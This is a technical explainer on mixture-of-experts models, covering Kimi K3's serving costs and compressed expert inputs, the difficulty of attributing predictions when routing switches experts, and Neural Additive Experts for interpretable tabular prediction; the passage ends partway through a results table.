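The Dell edition of the Kimi K3 model card lists a server with Nvidia B300 processors as compatible. The server's eight processors have a little over 2 TB of memory in total, so the model fits in one very expensive machine. Yet Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi website recommends 64 or more processors with fast connections between them. Spread over 64 processors, the weights take up only about 24 GB on each, so the extra processors are for speed rather than capacity.

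### Filling the batches

Reading weights from memory often takes a processor longer than calculating with them. Servers therefore process many users' requests together, so that each weight they read serves several tokens. When generating replies, a model produces one token at a time for each user, so 64 users make a batch of 64 tokens. A dense model uses each weight it reads for all 64 tokens. In Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, each expert would process an average of only about 1.1 tokens per batch.

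The batch would still need most of the experts. If each token's choice were random and independent, the number of different experts in use in one layer would be

$$896\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{16}{896}\right)^{64}\right) \approx 613$$

The processors would have to read more than two thirds of the layer's expert weights and use each for fewer than two tokens. Sparse routing would still reduce the arithmetic, but it would not greatly reduce the number of weights read.

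Elango and colleagues calculate how large a batch must be before arithmetic becomes the slower step. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which chooses 8 of 128 experts, running on 64 Nvidia GB200 processors, their formula gives a minimum of 1,418 tokens per expert at a time. They say that services that have to answer quickly usually supply a few hundred. But the formula counts the arithmetic of only one matrix per expert, and each expert in this model has three. Counting all three, at the 4-bit precision they assume, lowers the threshold to about 400, which is much closer to what those services supply.

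A sparser model needs more users to reach any such threshold. To give every expert 400 tokens, the Qwen model needs 6,400 tokens in a batch, and Kimi K3 would need 22,400. Sparser models therefore suit a company with many customers better than a small laboratory running its own copy.

### Moving tokens between processors

In every mixture layer, tokens travel to their experts' processors and back. In the Qwen example, Elango and colleagues estimate that these transfers take about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Counting all three matrices reduces the factor to about three, so communication still takes longer than arithmetic when batches are big. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a single program for V4's expert layers that transfers data and calculates at the same time, but with a factor of three, this overlap can hide only part of the delay.

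Uneven loads add to the waiting, and even a perfectly balanced router spreads tokens evenly only on average. If 64 tokens were routed at random, about 280 of Kimi K3's 896 experts in a given layer would receive no tokens, while the busiest would receive about six. Real batches are probably less even, since requests on the same subject tend to use the same experts.

Moonshot uses a method called Quantile Balancing to correct long-run imbalance. A quantile is the score that a given share of tokens exceeds, so it can be used to calculate directly how far an expert's scores have to shift for the expert to get its fair share of tokens. This replaces the bias method's gradual adjustments and removes a setting that engineers had to tune. Moonshot also developed a training method that gives the processors equal loads, so that they don't have to wait for one another.

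### Experts that read a compressed vector

Shorter vectors would reduce both the weights that processors read and the data they exchange. This is the idea behind LatentMoE, the design that Elango and colleagues propose. A matrix $W_\downarrow$, which all the routed experts in a layer share, compresses the hidden state from *d* numbers to a smaller number ℓ. The chosen experts work on the compressed vector, and a second shared matrix, $W_\uparrow$, expands the weighted sum of their outputs back to *d* numbers:

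$$y = W_\uparrow \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(W_\downarrow x) + \sum_{\text{shared}} E_j(x)$$

The router and the shared experts still read the full hidden state *x*.

Elango and colleagues also considered running fewer experts, which would reduce the traffic, and giving each expert fewer neurons, which would reduce the reading. But they expect either change to harm quality, because fewer neurons would process each token. Shortening the vector avoids this, as long as it still has room for the information the task requires. In a test model with 16 billion parameters, quality held up when they compressed the vector to a quarter of its length and stored four times as many experts to make up for their smaller size.

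Their recommended version also runs four times as many experts on each token, which uses up the savings and brings the cost back to roughly that of an ordinary mixture. They compared the designs in models with about 95 billion total parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens:

| Design | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 8.5 billion | 29.3 | 40.3 | 64.4 |
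| Compressed, same number active | 5.6 billion | 34.8 | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Compressed, four times as many active | 8.4 billion | 34.9 | 41.5 | 64.9 |

The gain is large on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but small on code and maths. The model in the middle row may matter more to a company with a tight budget, since it does about as well as the standard one or better with a third fewer active parameters. In a second test, with models of 73 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the recommended version gained more on code (55.1 against 52.0) and maths (80.2 against 78.3).

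The recommended version is sometimes slower than a standard mixture. On two Nvidia H100 processors, the 73-billion-parameter model ran 12 per cent slower than the standard one with a single request, 4 per cent faster with four, and 6 per cent slower with 128. Elango and colleagues also project that a standard version of Kimi K2 would need 350 billion more parameters to match a compressed one, and would run 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. This projection is much less certain than the measurements because it relies on a simulator and on a trend in dense models' test scores.

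Kimi K3 uses a modified form of the design. Its hidden state has 7,168 numbers and its routed experts read 3,584, so Moonshot compressed by a factor of two, whereas Elango and colleagues used four. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains the compression as a way to reduce traffic to and from the experts, which in an ordinary mixture grows in proportion to the number of active experts. If each number takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back, using full vectors with 16 experts in each of 92 layers would move up to 32 MB per token. Compression halves this.

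During training, the compressed path also made values grow out of control at this scale, because it runs a token through nearly four matrix multiplications in a row. Moonshot added a step that rescales the vector before $W_\uparrow$ expands it, and a new activation function that limits large values. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, but it attributes the gain to the new architecture, training methods and data together, so the figure does not isolate the effect of compression.

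Compression makes the model easier to interpret in one respect. $W_\downarrow$ must discard at least 3,584 of the 7,168 dimensions, and it discards the same ones for every routed expert in a layer, so an analyst can tell from the weights which directions in the hidden state never reach these experts. The rescaling step likely acts on the sum of the experts' outputs, which would make interpretation harder. The size of each expert's contribution would then depend on what the others produced, so removing one expert would change the contributions of the rest.

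### How many sets of experts are possible

The number of ways to choose 16 experts out of 896 is

$$\binom{896}{16} = \frac{896!}{16!\;880!} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{33}$$

and that is for a single layer. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs per layer, few enough for a person to look at each in turn. DeepSeek-V3 has about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more experts but chooses fewer of them, so it has only about 4 × 10¹².

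Elango and colleagues treat this number as a reason for their design's better results. Multiplying both the number of experts and the number chosen by a factor *α* raises the number of sets at least to the power *α*:

$$\binom{\alpha N}{\alpha k} \ge \binom{N}{k}^{\alpha}$$

With the same number of expert parameters, Kimi K3 could have had 448 full-width experts and run 8 of them, which would have allowed about 4 × 10¹⁶ sets of experts. Halving the width roughly squared that number. The experiments don't show that more combinations let a model fit its computation more closely to each token, though this is plausible. When Elango and colleagues compressed the vector without adding experts, quality fell, but so did the number of stored parameters, so either the compression or the loss of parameters could be the cause.

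A model might not use every set of experts available to it, because the hidden states that occur in real text may fill only a small part of the space of possible hidden states. The router itself rules out very few sets. If the hidden state has more dimensions than there are experts, and no expert's row in the router's matrix is a linear combination of the others, then every ranking of the experts is produced by some hidden state.

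There are too many possible sets of experts to study one by one. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about eight for every possible set in a layer. The same amount of text could activate at most one in 2 × 10²⁰ of Kimi K3's sets, so almost none of them will ever run. Pairs are more manageable. A K3 layer has 400,960 possible pairs of experts and each token activates 120 of them, so a sample of a million tokens would contain the average pair about 300 times, but the average group of three only about five times. An analyst therefore has to describe single experts or pairs, and hope that a description still holds when the other active experts change.

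The choice of experts is easy to explain in DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture layers, which have no trained router. A fixed formula assigns experts from the token's number in the vocabulary, so "bank" always goes to the same experts, whether the text is about rivers or money.

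## Why experts that read the whole input blur feature attribution

Knowing which experts ran, and even why, does not show how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Writing about tabular data, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) argue in *Neural Additive Experts* that standard mixtures make these contributions hard to identify, because every expert reads the full input vector and the router combines the experts' outputs into one prediction. They think this gives up decomposability, the ability to split a prediction into separate contributions from the input features.

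### Exact shares in an additive model

An additive model makes predictions of the form

$$f(x) = \omega_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_j)$$

where $\omega_0$ is a constant and each function $f_j$ reads a single input feature. If feature *j* changes from a reference value $r_j$ to $x_j$, the prediction changes by $f_j(x_j) - f_j(r_j)$, and no other feature appears in this expression.

Suppose a model prices a house at 100,000 euros, plus 3,000 for each square metre, minus 1,000 for each year of age. Twenty extra square metres then add 60,000 euros to the price of any house, old or new. The features' shares add up exactly to the difference in price between a house and the reference house, and plots of all the $f_j$ show everything the model does.

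These shares describe the model exactly, but the model may still be wrong about houses. If large houses tend to be in expensive districts and the table has no column for district, the share for area will include some of the district's effect. Other kinds of explanation can take a lot of computing, even for additive models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports that the difficulty depends heavily on the type of input and, for some types, on the component functions.

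### Two experts and a threshold

In a mixture's prediction, $y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i$, the set of chosen experts, their weights and their outputs all depend on the whole of *x*. This rules out a separate share for each feature even when every expert is itself additive. Take two features and two linear experts, of which one runs at a time:

$$A(x) = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad B(x) = -x_1 + 3x_2$$

The router picks expert A when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and expert B otherwise. To find out what $x_1 = 1$ contributes, we can set it to 0 and see how the prediction changes.

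- If $x_2 = 0.5$, A runs both times. The prediction drops from 2 to 1, so $x_1$ was contributing +1.
- If $x_2 = -2$, B runs both times. The prediction rises from −7 to −6, so $x_1$ was contributing −1.
- If $x_2 = -0.5$, A runs at first, but B takes over when $x_1$ is removed. The prediction drops from 0 to −1.5, so $x_1$ was contributing +1.5.

No single curve $f_1$ could produce all three answers. The third answer is also larger than either expert would give, since A multiplies $x_1$ by 1 and B by −1. As $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 with $x_2$ fixed at −0.5, B runs until $x_1$ reaches 0.5, and the prediction falls by 0.5. Then A takes over, and the prediction jumps from −2 to −0.5. A then raises it by 0.5. The two gradual changes cancel out, so the whole effect is the jump of 1.5.

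Gradient times input, a common attribution method that takes little compute, multiplies the slope at the actual input by the feature's value. At $x_2 = -0.5$ this gives 1 × 1 = 1, because the slope of A does not reflect the switch to B.

### The expert term and the gate term

When several experts run together, their weights also shift with the input. As long as the set of chosen experts stays the same, the product rule gives the slope for feature *j*:

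$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in T} g_i\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{expert term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in T} E_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{gate term}}$$

The expert term measures how the outputs of the chosen experts respond to the feature, and the gate term how the router redistributes weight among them. If the weights come from a softmax over the chosen experts' scores, and $w_{ij}$ is the number by which the router multiplies feature *j* in the score of expert *i*, the gate term equals

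$$\sum_{i \in T} g_i\,(w_{ij} - \bar{w}_j)\,E_i, \qquad \bar{w}_j = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,w_{ij}$$

The router term is zero if the chosen experts all give the same output, or if the feature affects all their scores equally. Otherwise it can outweigh the expert term. Suppose experts A and B both run, with router scores of $x_1 + x_2$ and 0. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$, their weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and the expert term for $x_1$ is 0.269 − 0.731 = −0.462. Raising $x_1$ also shifts weight from B, whose output is −7, to A, whose output is −3. This adds 0.786, so the total slope is +0.324. Someone who looked only at the experts would wrongly conclude that a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the prediction.

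### Where the choice of experts changes

The formula for the slope fails where the set of chosen experts changes. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the space of inputs as divided into regions. The same experts run throughout a region, and the output changes smoothly within it. At a border, an active and an inactive expert have equal scores, so they would also receive the same weight *g*, and the output jumps by

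$$g\,(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

Each region has up to *k*(*N* − *k*) such borders, one for each pair of an active and an inactive expert. With 8 of 256 experts active, the maximum is 1,984.

Although exact ties take up no volume, inputs close to a tie do. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input that drifts at random will eventually reach a border, and that the first one it meets is almost certainly a tie between just two experts. They also give a lower bound on the chance of crossing a border within a given time, which is exact if there is only one border. In the two-expert example, if the random drift in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of crossing is 29 per cent starting from (1, 0.5) and 72 per cent from (1, −0.5). Hidden states from real text do not drift at random, so these results are a better guide to the layout of the borders than to how often real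 inputs cross them.

Engineers can remove the jumps. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the top-k rule with a gate that sets negative scores to zero, so an expert's weight rises gradually from zero when it becomes active. Tran Huu and colleagues keep top-k routing but also run experts that score just below the cutoff, with weights that fade to zero. In a small language model that normally uses two of its 16 experts, this added an average of half an expert per token and lowered test perplexity from 35.52 to 34.35. Neither method makes the model additive, because the experts and the gate still read every feature.

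### What Shapley values and gradients recover

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. They credit each feature with its average contribution over all the possible sets of other features that could already be present. An absent feature takes a reference value, here 0. With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1 = 1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,x_2) - f(0,x_2)\big]$$

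At $x_2 = -0.5$ this is the average of 1 and 1.5, or 1.25.

Integrated gradients, another common method, follows a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and averages the slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The line from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5) lies in A's region, so the share of $x_1$ is 1. The table shows the attribution to $x_1 = 1$ under each method.

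| $x_2$ | Removal | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In an additive model, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values always agree, and gradient times input also agrees if the functions are straight lines through zero. Here the methods agree only in the first row. In the last row, $x_1$ affects the output, but its Shapley value is 0 because it averages a contribution of +1 when $x_2$ is absent and −1 when $x_2$ is present.

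Some disagreement is normal in any model whose features interact, but routing adds a further cause. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, split the change in output along a path into a smooth part and a sum of jumps:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j} \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

Here *t* runs from 0 to 1 along the path, and each $\tau_j$ is a point where the choice of experts changes. Measuring the slope at more points improves the estimate of the integral but still leaves out the jumps. When $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at $-0.5$, the integral is 0 and the jump is 1.5, so a gradient method that follows this path misses the entire effect.

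Shapley values do include the jumps, because they use the model's actual predictions, and they add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the reference prediction. But computing them exactly generally requires a prediction for every subset of the features. With *n* features there are $2^n$ subsets, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. *SHAPE* (2026), which applies Shapley values to experts instead of input features, notes that computing them exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually estimate them from a random sample of subsets. A gradient takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model, and integrated gradients needs one gradient for each step along the path.

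Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2022), in *FEAMOE*, offer a shortcut for mixtures of simple experts. They calculate the Shapley values of each expert separately, which is fast for linear models, and combine them using the router's weights:

$$\phi_j(y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\phi_j(E_i)$$

They present this as a theorem about the whole mixture, but their proof treats $g_i(x)$ as a constant. A Shapley value depends on predictions for inputs with some features replaced, and the router would give those inputs different weights. The formula therefore holds only with the weights frozen at their original values. In the last row of the table, it gives −1 instead of 0. Frozen weights are fine for describing how the active experts processed an input. But they can give the wrong answer to a rejected loan applicant who asks what a higher income would have changed, because the router might have chosen other experts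 at that income.

### Tests on trained mixtures

Language models show the same problem on a larger scale. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested integrated gradients on OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model. The shares should add up to the difference between the predicted token's score for the real prompt and its score for a blank one. Across 60 questions, the median error was 56 per cent of that difference with 20 steps along the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts at every step to those selected for the real prompt, the error fell steadily, from 37 per cent with 50 steps to 17 per cent with 200.

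On this model, integrated gradients still gave a reasonable idea of which tokens mattered most, but not of how much each contributed. For 91 per cent of the predicted tokens, deleting input tokens in order of their attribution hurt the prediction more than deleting them in random order.

Xu and colleagues studied the influence of experts rather than input features, on two larger models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced active experts in two or three layers at once and measured how the score gap between two possible answers changed. They tried to predict the change from slopes and curvatures at five points between the old expert's output and the new one's. The average error was about half the average effect on Qwen and 30 per cent on Gemma. In most cases (92 per cent on Qwen and 84 per cent on Gemma), the replacement changed which experts at least one later layer used. When the experts in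 later layers were held fixed, the error shrank by a factor of more than 200 on Qwen and almost 90 on Gemma, while the effects stayed over 90 per cent as large. Using 20 points instead of five made almost no difference.

By adding an estimate of the later switches, the paper's own method reduced the error by 60 to 63 per cent on Qwen and 22 to 47 per cent on Gemma. But it took about 112 seconds to predict the effects of 32 replacements on Qwen. Running the altered model 32 times took 2.3 seconds and measured the effects exactly, so direct measurement is faster for a short list of candidates.

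The near-perfect predictions with fixed choices also depended on 32-bit arithmetic. On one set of questions, correcting for switches reduced the error on Qwen by 60 per cent at 32 bits but by only 6 per cent in earlier runs at 16 bits, so rounding must matter too. Nguyen used 16-bit arithmetic, which may be one reason why fixing the experts did not remove all the error on OLMoE.

How the experts divide the work also seems to affect attribution. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) trained a standard sparse mixture to classify pictures of app screens. They then masked the parts of each input that an attribution method had ranked highest. The score of the predicted class fell by 25.8 points, compared with 5.6 when they masked parts at random, a gap of 20.2. Adding a training penalty for similarity between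 the experts' internal representations widened the gap to 29.0 and left accuracy about the same.

In a second mixture, training the experts for set roles did not help by itself. The gap was 13.2 with roles and 16.5 without. Combining roles with the penalty gave a gap of 29.1, though results varied widely over three training runs. Overlap between experts may therefore make attributions less reliable, but masking tests only whether a method finds the parts that matter and gives little evidence of whether their shares are the right size.

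### How far the argument reaches

Dense networks are not additive either. Each neuron in a dense feed-forward layer takes in every coordinate of the input and responds non-linearly, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Replacing a dense layer with a mixture therefore loses no additivity, but it does lose continuity. A neuron that switches on starts from an output of zero, so a dense network's output has no jumps, and integrated gradients adds up correctly if the steps are small enough. The loss is much greater compared with an additive model, but this matters only where such a model would be accurate enough to use instead. Additive models are often accurate enough for tabular data, and Xiong and colleagues propose a mixture for such data that gives every input feature its own experts.

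A mixture layer's output can still be split exactly by expert. A dense layer's output can be split similarly by neuron, but into thousands of small pieces, where a mixture might have eight. An expert's share describes what it added for a given input. It does not predict what would happen without that expert, because the router would choose a replacement and later layers might choose different experts too. Some methods therefore look beyond the layer's output. For example, *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) scores an expert by how much it raises the log-probability of the predicted word.

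In language models, even an exact split of the attribution by coordinate would be of little use. An expert's input is a hidden state, whose coordinates have no meaning individually, unlike the columns of a table, so a reader would learn nothing about the prompt from the share assigned to coordinate 212. Compressing the experts' input, as Kimi K3 does, doesn't help, because each number in the compressed vector is a weighted sum of all the coordinates in the hidden state.

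Concept features are a more promising unit, at least for explaining the router. A linear router's score for an expert is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state as a sum of concept features, the score therefore splits into a share for each feature, plus a remainder for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *RouterInterp* (2026) builds on this to estimate how much each concept feature adds to the margin between an expert's score and the score it must beat to be selected. This can explain why an expert ran, but it is still as hard as before to divide up what the expert then did with those concepts.

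The other natural unit is the token, but by the time a hidden state reaches an expert, attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens. The model's own output also becomes part of its input. In Nguyen's tests on OLMoE, the words the model had already generated received 29 per cent of the attribution for the next word, and the user's question received 25 per cent. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and divided the attribution among the prompt tokens only, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Dense language models also feed their output back in as input, so anyone attributing their predictions must also decide which tokens should share the attribution.

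## Giving each input feature its own experts

Xiong and colleagues designed Neural Additive Experts for tabular data, where the columns have names and people often want to know how much each one mattered. Each expert receives a single input feature, so its output cannot mix features. The gate, or router, still receives all the features. The design extends an older kind of additive model that has one small neural network per feature.

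### One network per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input feature its own neural network, trained the networks together, and summed their outputs to make a prediction. They then shifted each network's output so that it averaged zero over the training data, so a positive output raises the prediction above the average and a negative one lowers it. In their model of Californian house prices, the output of the longitude network jumps sharply around San Francisco and Los Angeles.

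Ordinary networks tend to smooth out such jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tried neurons that multiply the input by $e^w$ instead of *w*, so a weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55. Zhang, Martinelli and John report in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) that ordinary neurons seem to have worked better in later studies.

The model had a root-mean-square error of 0.562 on the house prices, compared with 0.728 for linear regression and 0.492 for an unrestricted network. An additive model misses interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the effect of longitude depends on latitude, which determines whether a house at a given longitude is on the coast or far inland.

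Pairwise-interaction models extend the additive formula with a second sum, which has one function for each pair of features:

$$\sum_{j<l} f_{jl}(x_j, x_l)$$

A heat map can show each pair's function, but *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The housing data have 8 features and 28 pairs, while a table with 90 features has 4,005 pairs. Developers often keep only some pairs, for instance by repeatedly adding the one that reduces the error most.

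### Several experts per feature

Neural Additive Experts have *K* experts for each feature (four in the main experiments), whose weights depend on the whole input. A small encoder network turns feature *i* into a vector $h_i$ of 128 numbers. Each expert for that feature then turns the vector into a single number $o_{ik}$, a candidate contribution to the prediction.

The gate computes *K* scores for each feature:

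$$s_i = \mu_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ji}^{\top} h_j$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a list of trained constants, and the matrix $A_{ji}$ determines how feature *j* affects the choice among feature *i*'s experts. A softmax turns the scores into weights $g_{ik}$, and the model adds everything up:

$$o_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{ik}\,o_{ik}, \qquad \hat{y} = \omega_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

Suppose that at some longitude one expert proposes +0.8 and another −0.4. If the other features lead the gate to weight them 0.25 and 0.75, longitude contributes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Different latitudes would give different weights, but the contribution would always stay between −0.4 and 0.8, because the weights are positive and sum to 1. In general,

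$$\min_k o_{ik} \;\le\; o_i \;\le\; \max_k o_{ik}$$

These bounds follow from the architecture, so they also hold for houses unlike any in the training data. The bounds form a band instead of a single curve when plotted against longitude.

The gate can drop the lowest-scoring experts, as in top-k routing, but in the main experiments all four experts ran every time, so those models were not sparse. In a separate test on the housing data, running four of eight experts did about as well as running all eight.

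Xiong and colleagues illustrate the idea with simulated data. The first feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$y = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + x_2 \sin(4\pi x_1) + \text{noise}$$

At $x_1 = 1/8$ the sine is 1, so *y* is near 0.625 if $x_2 = 1$ and near −1.375 if $x_2 = -1$. In an additive model, changing $x_2$ can only move the whole curve up or down, so the two waves cancel out and the best additive fit is the straight line $x_1 - 1/2$. The neural additive model learned nearly that line. The model with several experts for $x_1$ recovered both waves. In a similar test, its error was 0.107, compared with 0.711 for the neural additive model.

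During training, a penalty discourages a feature's experts from disagreeing. For each training example it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(o_{ik} - \bar{o}_i\big)^2$$

where $\bar{o}_i$ is the average of the experts' outputs for feature *i*. If they all agree, the weights make no difference, and the model is additive. Xiong and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model's disagreement never grows as *λ* rises, and that it vanishes in the limit.

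### How two experts produce a product

It may seem odd that experts which each read one feature can represent an interaction. Take a product $u(x_i)\,v(x_j)$, and choose a number *C* larger than $|v|$ ever gets. Feature *i* needs two experts, with outputs $+C\,u(x_i)$ and $-C\,u(x_i)$. The gate reads $x_j$ and gives them the weights

$$g_{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{v(x_j)}{C}\Big), \qquad g_{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{v(x_j)}{C}\Big)$$

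The weights differ by $v(x_j)/C$, so the weighted sum is

$$o_i = (g_{+} - g_{-})\,C\,u(x_i) = u(x_i)\,v(x_j)$$

For example, let *u* and *v* be the features themselves, with $x_i = 2$, $x_j = 3$ and *C* = 5. The experts output +10 and −10, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted sum is 8 − 2 = 6. A softmax produces these weights when the first expert's score exceeds the second's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

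Sums of such products can approximate any continuous function of two features as closely as desired. With enough experts, the model can therefore approximate any pairwise-interaction model whose functions are continuous. It also trains faster when there are many features. With 512 features, a training run took about three minutes, whereas the neural pairwise model had not finished after an hour.

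### Accuracy and additivity on house prices

Xiong and colleagues compared many models on the Californian house prices.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.735 |
| Neural additive model | 0.572 |
| Neural Additive Experts, each gate reading only its own feature | 0.553 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.501 |
| Best pairwise-interaction model | 0.476 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 |
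| XGBoost, a large set of decision trees | 0.443 |

The version in the third row had 64 experts per feature but did little better than a neural additive model. Nearly all of the improvement appears only when the gate takes the other features as input.

The exact ranking depends on the set-up, since Agarwal and colleagues had measured 0.532 for XGBoost on the same data. The size of the gain also varies between datasets. In predicting the release year of songs, the new model had a mean squared error of 78.66, compared with 85.25 for a neural additive model and 78.48 for an ordinary network. On four classification tasks, it matched the best additive model or beat it by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

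To measure how far a model is from additive, Xiong and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in each feature's contribution depends on that feature's own value, and average over the features. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$\text{Additivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o_i \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(o_i)}$$

| *λ* | Additivity | Error |
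|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The main results use *λ* = 0.1, where other features account for an average of 44 per cent of the variation in a feature's contribution. Raising *λ* to 1 reduces accuracy only slightly. At 10, the model is close to additive but does worse than an ordinary network, and at 100 it is fully additive and slightly worse than a neural additive model. Adjusting the penalty therefore trades accuracy against additivity on this dataset, but no setting gives both near-additivity and an error close to XGBoost's.

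The average can also make a model look more additive than it is. If a model of the two-branch data puts the whole effect under $x_1$, the straight line has a variance of 1/12 and the wave adds 1/2, so the value of $x_1$ explains only 14 per cent of the variation in its contribution. The contribution of $x_2$ is constant, which counts as perfectly additive, so the average is 0.57. Xiong and colleagues measured 0.597 on these data with *λ* = 0.1.

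### Credit for an interaction

Xiong and colleagues argue that their model keeps attribution clear because every prediction is a sum with one term per feature. The sum is exact, but different sums can give the same predictions. If the correct answer is $x_1 x_2$, the model can put the product under either feature or divide it between them. For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$:

| Where the model puts the product | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Prediction |
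|---|---|---|---|
| Under $x_1$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Under $x_2$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Half under each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All the versions make the same predictions for every input, so no amount of data can show which one is right. The penalty is lower for some versions than for others. If the two features have the same distribution and two experts each, dividing the product evenly between them halves the penalty compared with assigning it all to one feature, because the penalty squares the disagreement. But a penalty with a different formula could be lowest for a different division, so a lower penalty is not evidence about which feature matters more.

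The bounds are easy to misread for the same reason. In the first row, $x_2$ contributes zero, and its upper and lower bounds can also be zero. Yet changing $x_2$ from 3 to −3 changes the prediction from 6 to −6, because the gate uses $x_2$ to weight the experts for $x_1$. A loan applicant who saw a contribution of zero for income might wrongly conclude that earning more would make no difference.

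Pairwise-interaction models have a related problem, which Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, analyse. These two formulas are the same function:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; (x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$$

The left side gives each feature an effect of its own, while the right side has only an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues propose a convention, the functional ANOVA, that leaves in the interaction only what functions of single features cannot explain. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the product splits into

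$$x_1x_2 = m_1m_2 + m_2(x_1-m_1) + m_1(x_2-m_2) + (x_1-m_1)(x_2-m_2)$$

If the features have means of 0, the whole product is an interaction, but if their means are 1, each feature also has its own effect with a slope of 1. The split is unique for a given data distribution, but the same model would have a different split on a different population.

This convention assigns an interaction to the pair of features, but Neural Additive Experts have no term for a pair, so the interaction has to appear under one or both features. Researchers can isolate the part of the gate that links two features and plot the result. For longitude and latitude, the plot shows higher prices on the coast and, in some places, lower prices inland at the same longitude.

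Xiong and colleagues count it as an advantage that their model needs 8 plots for the housing data, while a full pairwise model needs 36. But the 8 plots show only the band for each feature and where the training examples fell within it. Working out why a particular house is near the bottom of the band requires examining the gate, where much of the complexity has moved. The gate has a matrix for each of the 64 ordered pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself.

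Even a strictly additive model doesn't always have a unique explanation. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which one feature was almost exactly the square of another. Two neural additive models, each using a different one of these features, had nearly the same error (0.528 and 0.539) but explained the data differently. The researchers urge restraint in calling such models interpretable.

In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) study a similar model for time series, where some variables scale the contributions of others. They prove that the interactions are unique under certain conditions. One is that a variable with its own contribution must not also scale another variable's. The gate in Neural Additive Experts lets every feature do both. They also suggest training the model twice from different random starting points to check whether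 it finds the same interactions. It did on air-quality data from Beijing but not on a set of development indicators.

The same check would be worth doing before relying on an attribution from Neural Additive Experts. Xiong and colleagues trained the housing model with ten random seeds and report that the error hardly varied, but feature attributions can still differ between models with the same error.

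### Trees and linear models as experts

Another approach is to let each expert read all the features but keep the expert itself simple. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, send each input to a single expert, which is either a linear model or a small decision tree. The gate can be a linear model too, or a neural network. They tested the four combinations, with 20 experts each, on sales figures from Rossmann stores:

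| Experts | Error with a linear gate | Error with a network gate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 1,299 | 671 |
| Small decision trees | 821 | 548 |

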